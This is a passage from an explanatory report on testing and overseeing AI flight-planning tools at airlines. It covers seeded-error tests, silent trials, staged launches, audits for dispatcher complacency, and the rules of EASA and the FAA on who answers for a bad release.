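In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had some participants press a button whenever they wanted software to take over a steering task for ten seconds. Others received the same pattern of switches without controlling it. Those with the button managed their simulated resources worse and reported a higher workload. This suggests that choosing when to switch is extra work, which an airline could spare dispatchers by scheduling their manual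 practice. The experiment does not show whether manual periods help, because every group switched between manual and automatic control.

For example, each dispatcher could plan one flight per normal shift with the tool's recommendation hidden, then compare the two plans and discuss any large difference with a colleague. The comparison would give dispatchers the feedback that Volz's students lacked. If the exercise took 20 minutes, it would use about a seventh of the spare time on a desk with 45 flights and more than a third on a desk with 60. The airline should postpone the exercise on storm days, but it would then also need to provide recorded storm days at the practice desk, because otherwise dispatchers would practise only in easy weather.

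New dispatchers need more than this, because they may never have planned flights without the tool. Akhtar warns that if AI handles most routine cases, they will have fewer chances to gain the experience that helps them recognise unusual ones. He suggests working through historical cases in training. The pilots Volz interviewed thought it vital to learn the calculations by hand before using software. An airline could likewise have trainees plan a set number of flights unaided before they see their first recommendation.

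## Testing the tool and its users before and after launch

An airline that has trained its dispatchers and given them time to check plans still doesn't know how many of the tool's errors they will catch. The safest way to find out is to test dispatchers with the tool on past flights first, then bring it into live work gradually.

| Stage | What to measure | Result that should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
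| Replay past flights | Known problems missed, by type, and false alarms on sound flights | A missed problem that could endanger a flight, or too high a miss rate for any type |
| Test the tool, the user and both together | Problems caught in each condition | Dispatchers with the tool catch fewer serious problems than dispatchers without it |
| Run in the background | Misses, false alarms and missing data on live flights | A serious miss, or more flags on a storm day than the desks could handle |
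| Launch in stages | Faulty plans that captains or controllers catch later, workload, and return to the old process | An unsafe plan released because of the tool, or a desk that cannot work without it |
| Monitor | Audits, seeded tests, logs and near misses | A clear fall in the share of errors dispatchers catch, which should suspend the function concerned |

The airline should write down its limits before the test starts, because early success makes it tempting to cut the test short. In 2012 American Airlines and NASA tried Dynamic Weather Routes, software that looks for quicker routes around storms for aircraft already in the air. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan for staff to evaluate routes for 100 flights before requesting any, but staff soon found some that looked ready to use and requested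 them. The risk was small because a coordinator, the dispatcher, the crew and a controller all had to accept each route. A tool that changes plans by itself has no such checks, so good early results are a poor reason to skip a stage of testing.

### Replaying past flights

Testers first give the tool the notices, forecasts and plans from past flights, including some with known problems. They must include only what was available at the time, because a later forecast would make the tool look better than it is. Famous incidents are poor tests of a language model, which may have learned the official report in training. Changing the airport, dates and numbers reduces this risk.

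Real problems are rare, so most of the test has to use seeded problems, which testers plant in the work in a safe setting. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified original, and making one known change to it. For example, testers could take a sound flight and raise the crane beyond the runway from 40 metres to 55, too tall for the jet to clear with the required margin. If the tool passes both versions, it has missed the crane. If it flags both, it was reacting to something else, and a test with only the taller crane would have counted that as a success.

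Many of the changes should fall close to a limit, such as a runway closing one minute before the flight arrives. Airlines already test take-off software this way, comparing its results with the aircraft's flight manual at ordinary values, extremes and break points. EASA's *Conduct of Accuracy Tests for Type B Electronic Flight Bag Application* (2024) warns that operators' methods for these tests are not always adequate.

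### How many problems a test needs

Suppose the airline wants to show that the tool misses fewer than 1% of problems. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of a perfect score on *n* separate problems would be:

*chance of missing none = 0.99ⁿ*

If the miss rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score on 299 problems would be just under 5%. A perfect score on about 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues give surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, the upper limit on the risk is about 3 ÷ *n*.

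A good tool can easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of problems, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. A larger test is fairer because it can allow one miss in 473 problems or two in 628. The airline has to choose the test's size in advance, since adding problems after each miss gives a poor tool extra chances to pass.

The 300 problems must also differ from one another. If they all involve the same crane, the test measures only how well the tool handles that crane. If they cover six types of problem with 50 of each, a tool that gets a perfect score could still miss about 6% of any one type. An airline that needs a separate miss rate for runway closures must test the tool on about 300 closures.

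### The tool, the user and the two together

A tool that passes tests on its own may still work badly with a dispatcher. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the results allowed that second comparison, and the experiments varied widely, so the averages do not predict how well dispatchers will work with a particular tool. Still, the difference between the two comparisons shows why an airline needs to test dispatchers alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

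In an invented test with 100 problems, the tool flags 95, and dispatchers working without it catch 80.

| | Caught among the 95 the tool flags | Caught among the 5 it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers alone | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Tool alone | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Together, with full checking | 95 | 4 | 99 |
| Together, with complacency | 95 | 1 | 96 |
| Together, with real flags dismissed | 89 | 4 | 93 |

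The complacent dispatchers catch 96 problems with the tool, compared with 80 alone, but only the middle column shows that they miss four of the five problems the tool misses. Five problems are too few to measure reliably how often dispatchers catch what the tool misses, so the testers need to hide the tool's flag on some of the others. With about 100 hidden flags, they could estimate the share of these problems that dispatchers catch to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the same few dispatchers see most of them.

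Testing dispatchers without the tool can also reveal that it adds little. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes software that warns pilots when a landing approach is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups said they typically recognise such approaches already and know what to do. Only a test without the software would show whether they are right.

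An airline could test the tool by itself with the exercises it gives to new dispatchers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar approach at NATS, the British air traffic service, where researchers adapted the assessment for trainee controllers so that AI agents could take it.

Asking dispatchers how sure they are cannot replace measuring which errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code failed visibly, and some contained a fault that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults and remained highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have exposed the fault.

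### What airport X-ray screening can teach

Airports have long planted fake threats in baggage screeners' live work. Their machines add images of fictional bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image.

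The fictional item is safe because it exists only on one screen and disappears within moments. A fictional runway closure could spread much further. The dispatcher might add fuel, the load planner might remove cargo, and the captain might change the route, all before anyone revealed the test. Hiding a genuine flag on a live flight would be worse, because the danger would be real. Airlines should therefore seed problems only at a practice desk that runs a copy of an earlier day's traffic and has no live connection for filing plans, sending messages or signing releases.

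Dispatchers at a practice desk know they are being tested, and people find more problems when they expect them. Keeping seeded problems rare helps, but makes testing slower. At 2.9%, the rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a practice shift of 45 flights would contain about 1.3 problems, so 100 problems would take 77 shifts. With five problems a shift, it would take only 20 shifts, but dispatchers would check more than they do at work.

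The seeded problems also have to look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one projected image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, though removing it would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. An unusual number or an overly tidy sentence could likewise reveal that a NOTAM was invented, so it is safer to alter a genuine one.

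Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, the screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. Their scores on the images rose over four years, perhaps because they improved or because they had seen the same images before. An airline should likewise assume that practice scores overstate real performance, and should keep replacing the practice problems.

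Such scores are better for judging a group than one person. The researchers needed about 100 images per screener to roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual. A dispatcher who worked one practice shift a month, at 1.3 problems per shift, would need more than six years to reach 100 problems.

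### Running the tool in the background

Next, the tool runs on live flights while dispatchers work as before and cannot see its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such trials in medicine across 16 countries. The software version must stay fixed during the trial, or the results will mix the performance of different versions.

A silent trial can expose faults that don't show up in replay, such as a weather feed that arrives late or a notice in an unfamiliar format. The airline compares the tool's flags with the problems that dispatchers, captains and controllers find. It should also check a sample of flights on which nobody found a problem, because the tool and the dispatcher may both have missed one.

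The trial should include the weather the tool will have to handle. McNally and colleagues analysed results from the end of July to the end of October because that period fell within the local thunderstorm season. A trial in a quiet winter month could not show how many flags would reach a desk on a stormy summer evening.

Running a tool in the background doesn't affect dispatchers' attention, so it cannot reveal complacency. It also doesn't guarantee that the tool is ready for later monitoring. In a SafeTeam Consortium document, the UK CAA reviews an assistant that forecasts complex traffic for controllers and runs in a shadow environment. The regulator found no way to detect a decline in forecast accuracy and no confidence intervals.

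### Launching in stages

Dispatchers on a few desks then start using the tool, while the number of flights per desk stays the same. If the airline also raised the workload at this stage, it could not tell whether dispatchers were checking less because of the tool or because of the extra flights.

For a fair comparison, an airline can give the tool to randomly chosen dispatch desks and run it unseen at the others. Penda Health, a primary-care provider, did this with an AI assistant for its clinicians, and the software logged the alerts that the comparison group would have received (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). With similar logs, an airline could check whether dispatchers who saw a flag handled the flight better than those who had the same kind of flagged flight but didn't see the flag.

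The launch also shows how much of its promised benefit a tool delivers in ordinary work. During the three months at American Airlines, Dynamic Weather Routes found possible savings of at least five minutes on 637 flights. Staff had time to evaluate 156 of the suggestions and accepted 71. The researchers could attribute only 11 route changes to the tool, which saved 78 minutes in total. Use later grew, and *Dynamic Weather Routes*, a report on two years of testing, gives a saving of 3,290 minutes on 526 flights. The researchers also checked whether the accepted routes stayed clear of storms. This tested the quality of the staff's decisions, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

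Six months is a reasonable minimum for this stage. The UK CAA's *AMC3 SPA.EFB.100(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)* sets this as the standard proving period for important new applications on pilots' tablets, and the regulator may ask for longer if the operator has too few flights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback (returning to the previous system). For an airline, testing rollback means switching the tool off on a calm day and checking whether the desks can still release their flights on time.

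### Auditing the flights nobody opened

After launch, auditors can check a random sample of unflagged flights. In the 150-flight example, one unflagged flight in 270 has a problem. If an auditor checks 10 flights a shift and recognises every problem:

*270 ÷ 10 = 27 shifts for each problem found*

Auditing 270 flights at ten minutes each takes 45 hours. An auditor who finds nothing in 27 shifts has also learned little, because there is a 37% chance of that result even if the assumed rate is right, and it is compatible with a rate three times as high.

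An airline that pooled the results from 20 such shifts a day would check 200 flights a day and find about five missed problems a week, enough to notice a large rise in ordinary errors. But if only one missed problem in 100 were dangerous, the audit would find a dangerous one about every 135 days. Seeded tests can present dispatchers with dozens of dangerous problems in that time, but they contain only problems that somebody thought of, so the airline still needs random audits to find the others.

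### Warning signs in the logs

Logs are quicker to collect than either audits or test scores, and three changes in them may indicate complacency.

| Change | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers accept more recommendations | The recommendations have improved | Compare acceptance of good and bad plans at the practice desk |
| Reviews become shorter | Dispatchers know the screen better, or the flags are easier | Compare reviews of similar flights |
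| Dispatchers open fewer original notices and forecasts | The summary screen now shows the important text | Check whether they catch errors that only the original reveals |

The average review time can change even if dispatchers' behaviour doesn't. Suppose hard flags take six minutes to review and easy ones take two. If half the flags are hard, the average is four minutes. If an update adds easy flags until only a quarter are hard, the average falls to three minutes, even though dispatchers still spend the same time on each kind.

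Healthy-looking logs can also be misleading. A dispatcher may open every notice without reading it, especially if managers count the clicks. In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that no single behaviour consistently separated good oversight from poor. Short instructions to an AI could reflect inattention or efficiency, and a long exchange could consist of little more than "fix this".

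A change in the logs is therefore a reason to run a seeded test, and the airline should base its next step on the result. If dispatchers caught 70 of 100 unflagged problems at launch and 62 a year later, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 50 would be strong evidence of a real decline, and the airline should then suspend the function or restore more manual checking until it finds the cause.

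### Retesting after updates

A new model version may be better on average and still fail on problems the old one caught. Suppose the old version missed 6 of 300 test problems and the new one missed 4. If three of those four are new misses, dispatchers who had learned the old tool's weak points will not expect them. The airline should examine each new miss before it accepts the update, and withhold some test problems from the vendor so the vendor cannot tune the model to them.

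*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions, organisations adjust their instructions to the model, and the documents it draws on change. Any of these can alter the output, sometimes without an announcement. Running the same 50 notices through the tool every night would reveal many such changes by morning. Before a planned update, the new version can run in the background on live flights alongside the current one, so people need to examine only the flights where the two outputs differ.

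Existing procedures won't necessarily trigger a retest. The UK's six-month evaluation does not apply to changes to an application that the regulator has already approved. North Macedonia CAA's *OPS CHK 010 EFB approval checklist* (2025), which follows European guidance for take-off and weight calculations, covers testing the exact version that crews will use, giving each version a unique number, and keeping records of all inputs and outputs for at least three months. For an AI planning tool, a year of records would be better because the airline could compare one storm season with the next.

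### Near misses and safety management

If a captain notices that the runway at the alternate airport will be closed and the dispatcher corrects the plan, the flight departs safely and the error may go unrecorded. A useful report of such a near miss includes the tool's version, its inputs and output, what the dispatcher saw, and who caught the error. The airline can then correct the fault, warn other users and turn the case into a new seeded problem. A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret, because the tool may have improved or people may have stopped noticing its errors.

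Dispatchers will report less if they expect punishment. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper that followed a Brussels meeting of about 240 aviation professionals, advises organisations to prevent AI safety data from being used for inappropriate discipline. Its central recommendation is to govern AI within the existing safety management system, which an airline uses to identify hazards, reduce risks and check that its measures work. The airline would then investigate a misread notice as it would a maintenance error, and make a named person responsible for correcting it.

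The paper also supports the staged approach. It recommends running AI alongside established methods first, expanding its use only after it has performed safely, and watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as operations or data change. Staff also need a procedure for when the tool fails or gives contradictory results. The principles are sensible, but the paper gives no sample sizes or acceptable miss rates, so each airline has to set its own.

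Two of its recommendations need more work. The paper proposes mandatory human review to prevent automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment, ordering participants to verify made no significant difference by itself. Its entry on tracing how an AI system reached a result only repeats the advice on cybersecurity. An airline that wants to investigate a near miss will have to decide which records to keep and make sure its vendor contract gives it access to them.

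## Rules, approval and legal responsibility

Testing can show an airline how far to trust a planning tool, but if a bad plan leads to an accident, legal responsibility still falls on the airline and the people who accepted the plan, not on the tool. Who those people are depends on the country.

### Who answers for a bad release

Suppose a language model misreads the height of a 90-metre crane as 90 feet, the take-off software accepts the flight, and the dispatcher and captain sign the release. At a scheduled US airline, the airline is responsible for operational control, and the dispatcher and captain are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. The FAA can fine the airline and suspend or revoke both people's certificates. The vendor doesn't sign the release, and its liability to the airline depends largely on their contract.

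In US law, eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* lets a dispatcher delegate the signing of a particular release but not the authority to dispatch. Software can therefore prepare the whole document, but a dispatcher still has to decide whether the flight may go.

Compliance with the signature rule depends on whether the signers believe the flight is safe. In the crane example, both people believed it was, so they complied without checking the crane's height. A complacent dispatcher usually holds this belief sincerely. The separate rule that dispatchers must be "thoroughly familiar" with the weather is more demanding, because a dispatcher who has read only the software's conclusion can hardly claim to meet it.

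Canada also has dispatchers share control with the captain, according to *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), a paper that IFALDA, the international federation of dispatchers' associations, submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. European rules place the responsibility primarily with the captain, although national authorities may let an airline give dispatchers part of it. Since 2022, EASA has required airlines to train dispatchers to ICAO's standards. Its *Regular update of the air operations rules* also proposed standards for dispatchers' duties.

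A European captain may therefore be the only person with the authority to refuse the crane plan.

### Which tools need approval

Ground planning software generally needs no certificate of its own. The FAA supervises it indirectly, through the airline's operating authorisations, manuals and training.

Apps on pilots' tablets, known as electronic flight bags, have their own rules. The FAA does not certify the design of an app if its failure would have at most a minor effect on safety. Airlines and charter companies still need FAA authorisation for their electronic flight bag programme, but private pilots do not. A private pilot can therefore read an AI summary of notices whose error rate no regulator has seen. European airlines need their national authority's approval for the more important apps, such as those that calculate take-off performance.

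Whether a failure is "minor" depends partly on the user. A summary that omits a runway closure has little effect if the pilot also reads the original notice, but otherwise may have a serious one.

The FAA set out its general approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap treats AI as a tool and warns against describing it as a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. It creates no legal duties, so a US airline that buys an AI planning tool still has to follow the ordinary dispatch rules.

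In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed a more specific test for AI tools used by approved organisations such as airlines. A tool may need no qualification (formal proof that it is fit for its use) if people fully and independently verify its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool's qualification should match the risk.

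By that test, the same software could need qualification at one airline but not at another. In the 150-flight example, the dispatcher opened about 15 flagged flights and did not open the other 135, so the airline relied on the tool without verification for 90% of its flights. An airline whose dispatchers check every plan against the original notices and weather would not be relying on the tool without verification for any flight.

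The test also gives airlines an incentive to promise more checking than they carry out. An airline could write "the dispatcher verifies all output" in its manual, avoid qualification, then assign 60 flights to each desk. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence that the checking happens, such as the share of planted errors that dispatchers catch.

### Three tools on EASA's scale

EASA sorts AI by how much authority the software has. At Level 0, it gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the software makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the software operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

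Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, on how the levels are subdivided. At Level 1A the software helps people with information, and at 1B it helps them with decisions. People can override the software's decisions at Level 3A but not at 3B. The table applies these definitions to planning tools.

| Tool | What the user still does | Likely level |
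|---|---|---|
| Notice translator that shows every notice | Reads them all and judges which matter | 1A |
| Notice summariser that ranks by importance | Decides from what the software puts first | 1B |
| Route recommender | Accepts or rejects each route | 1B |
| Automatic release, with a dispatcher reviewing each flight | Supervises every decision and can stop it | 2 |
| Automatic release, with a dispatcher seeing only exceptions | Steps in when the software raises a flag | 3A |
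| Automatic release that nobody can stop | Nothing | 3B |

The fourth and fifth rows could describe the same product. A vendor may call it Level 2 because a dispatcher oversees the desk, but if nobody looks at 135 of the 150 flights before they leave, it works like Level 3A for those flights. A regulator should therefore classify the tool by what dispatchers do on a normal shift. At a scheduled US airline, the last two rows would conflict with the rule that a dispatcher must authorise each flight.

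Mitchell says that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a Level 3B system before 2050. But airlines can already buy conventional software that acts by itself before departure. If it uses fixed rules rather than AI, it may never go through AI approval, although a dispatcher can become just as complacent about it.

### What Europe's first AI proposal would require

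EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on which the public can comment. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation website, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI that verifies other work without an independent human check. Under the last exclusion, an airline could not satisfy the rules by using one AI model to check another's interpretation of a notice.

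Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's draft rules cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that the agency will add hybrid and generative AI later. Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI in the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Waller also classes search and optimisation, the methods of a conventional route planner, as a kind of AI separate from machine learning. So the first rules would apply to a model trained to predict turbulence, but probably not to a route optimiser that uses its predictions or to a language model that summarises the notices for the same flight.

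For the systems it covers, the draft starts with a risk assessment. According to 120magl, the organisation rates each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), estimates how often it could occur, and then works to a matching level of assurance. The strictest likelihood category, "extremely improbable", means less than once in a billion hours of operation.

No test on a few hundred past flights can demonstrate anything close to that. The assessment of a planning tool will have to include other safeguards, and the dispatcher is an obvious one. If an airline assumes that dispatchers catch 95% of the tool's dangerous errors when they really catch 30%, they miss 70% instead of 5%. The risk from uncaught errors is then 14 times what the airline calculated, even if it correctly estimated how often the tool makes such errors.

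#### Over-reliance

EASA's earlier guidance treated over-reliance as an ethical issue, alongside users' emotional attachment to an AI system. Waller's slides show over-reliance moving to the human-factors objectives. This is an improvement because human-factors work usually involves watching people use the system, whereas a developer can answer an ethics question with a statement of principle.

According to 120magl, under the draft's section on human-centred design (DS.AI.170), the system should support a shared understanding of the situation between person and software, let tasks move between them, and help manage errors. For dispatch, this would favour a screen where the dispatcher can see what the software has done so far and take over a flight's planning.

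The slides link these objectives to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness is a weak protection. An airline could meet the awareness requirement with an hour of classroom training and still have dispatchers who miss most of the tool's errors.

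EASA's other requirements could close some of that gap. The agency told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. An airline that measures only the tool's accuracy will learn nothing about over-reliance, so it should also measure the share of the tool's errors that dispatchers catch.

#### Explanation

DS.AI.170 also requires "operational explainability", which 120magl describes as telling the user why the system made a recommendation. EASA's September paper has a broader version, in which users need enough information to understand a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the situation.

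The broader version is more useful in dispatch. Explanations can make advice more persuasive even when it is wrong, so a fluent paragraph on why the northern route is best could meet the narrower description and make complacency worse. The broader version also calls for stating assumptions that a dispatcher can check, such as "crane height read as 90 feet".

EASA's ban on AI that keeps learning in service would also help users. The agency told Halldale that suppliers would have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. Dispatchers would then at least know when the tool's weak points might have changed.

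### Where the European rules stood in late 2026

Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. It matters more to airlines than the first because it should specify which requirements apply to their planning software and who checks compliance. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

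Meanwhile, in June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, guidance that it later draws on to write rules. The new issue adds Level 3, advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August, and in September EASA still called the paper a proposal. An airline can use it to see what EASA is planning, but cannot get an automatic-release system approved under it.

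The AI Act reaches aviation mostly through these EASA rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules take account of its requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking, covers the fields that Article 108 identifies and others that AI affects. It lists the EU's Air Operations Regulation, which governs airlines, among the laws that the rulemaking is intended to amend.

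The EU also passed an amendment delaying the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It moved the requirements for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

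EASA's timetable matters more than either date for an airline's planning tool, because the detailed requirements will come from the aviation rules. Those rules will probably arrive during a five-year contract signed in 2026, so the contract should require the vendor to supply the test results, records and notice of updates that EASA's drafts already describe.

### The dispute over the dispatcher's role

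IFALDA's paper is the fullest statement of the dispatchers' case. It says that in some countries one person oversees hundreds of flights a day, with little time to analyse any of them, while automated systems interpret the notices, weather and airspace limits. The paper names no airlines and gives no counts, so it does not show how common this is. But if the description is accurate anywhere, the dispatchers there are not meaningfully checking plans.

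The federation wants ICAO to develop standards that require a tested way for people to override the software in every safety-critical dispatch task. It also wants training on how AI fails, clear accountability that stays with certified people, and defined tiers of staffing and qualification to replace ICAO's current wording, under which control should be "appropriate to the level of complexity". The proposal on staffing and qualification is the most practical, because an override is of little use to people who have no time to notice that they need it.

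IFALDA gives three reasons why AI cannot fully replace dispatchers: it struggles with ambiguous risks, it struggles with situations missing from its training data, and it cannot be held accountable. The first two have weakened as models have improved, but accountability does not depend on the software's quality. An airline can dismiss a careless dispatcher, and the FAA can take away the dispatcher's certificate, but neither penalty has any meaning for a program.

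The paper also argues that leaving control to the captain alone creates a single point of failure if communication with the ground is lost. This is less convincing, because a dispatcher who shares legal control still cannot pass on a new storm warning when the link is down. Shared control helps more before departure, when either the captain or the dispatcher can refuse the plan, and in flight while the link works. IFALDA calls the US and Canadian model highly effective but does not compare its accident record with Europe's.

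Other associations take similar positions. The US dispatchers' federation (ADF) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI should add to dispatchers' professional judgement, not replace it. Pilots' groups go further. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations call for people to keep full control and accountability in all operations. ECA, the European association, told Halldale that regulators should avoid wording that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. Taken literally, that would rule out much of EASA's Level 2.

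Airlines and vendors, however, have a good case for automation. Software applies the same checks to the fortieth flight of a shift as to the first. Southwest says automatic checks have improved compliance, and Alaska and Corendon report savings. Even IFALDA accepts that automation can improve efficiency and that AI can process large amounts of data.

People who plan without a tool's advice can also choose worse routes, as some pilots did in the 1994 rerouting experiment. A rule that sent every small altitude change to a dispatcher would take time away from harder decisions.

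Dispatchers' associations and vendors both have an interest in the outcome, since the associations represent a profession that automation could shrink, and the vendors sell products they say will let each desk handle more flights. Neither side has published how many unsafe plans get through with each way of working, which is the figure that would do most to settle the argument.

Aviation is replacing its short coded messages with XML, a format that labels each piece of data for computers. Dispatchers can read the old codes quickly, but XML is hard to read without software to display it. IFALDA asks ICAO to keep a readable version, or something equivalent, alongside the XML, which could satisfy both sides. IFALDA also questions the reliability of the private systems that convert the older messages.

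The crane example supports keeping both formats. If the height arrived in XML as 90 with the unit labelled as metres, the take-off software could convert it correctly, and no language model would have to extract it from a sentence. A dispatcher could catch a mistake in the label by reading the notice. Keeping both has few drawbacks, provided that they come from the same original and the screen shows any disagreement between them.

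### Does a human signature provide oversight?

A required signature gives a named person the power to stop a flight, and a manager who wants an on-time departure cannot simply overrule a refusal to sign. Logs and audits cannot replace that power, so there is good reason to keep the US rule and for European airlines to consider a similar one.

A dispatcher's signature is poor evidence that anyone examined the flight plan. A dispatcher who signed for 300 flights in an eight-hour shift, with an hour for breaks and handovers, would have an average of 84 seconds for each.

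*420 minutes ÷ 300 flights = 1.4 minutes per flight*

The dispatcher signs each release in the same way, whether responsible for 45 flights or 300. With 45 flights, the dispatcher has a little over nine minutes for each, but calls, routine work and flagged flights take up most of that time. With 300, the dispatcher has 84 seconds for each, even with no phone calls. A full review of all 300, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours.

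The threat of blame after an accident is unlikely to prevent errors by itself, since telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their decisions did not significantly reduce their errors. Requiring dispatchers to sign can do harm if it lets the airline and the vendor blame them for every missed error, because the companies then have less reason to fix the screen, the workload or the software.

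In its September paper, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The role of the invented dispatcher with 45 flights is probably realistic on a normal day but not on the storm day, when there was no time to check unflagged flights.

Before approving a decision-support tool, a regulator could require the airline to state what the dispatcher must check before signing, show from timed shifts that dispatchers have time for these checks, and set the number of flights above which it must add staff or delay departures. The airline would also have to show, in tests with errors deliberately planted in the tool's output, that dispatchers catch enough of them.
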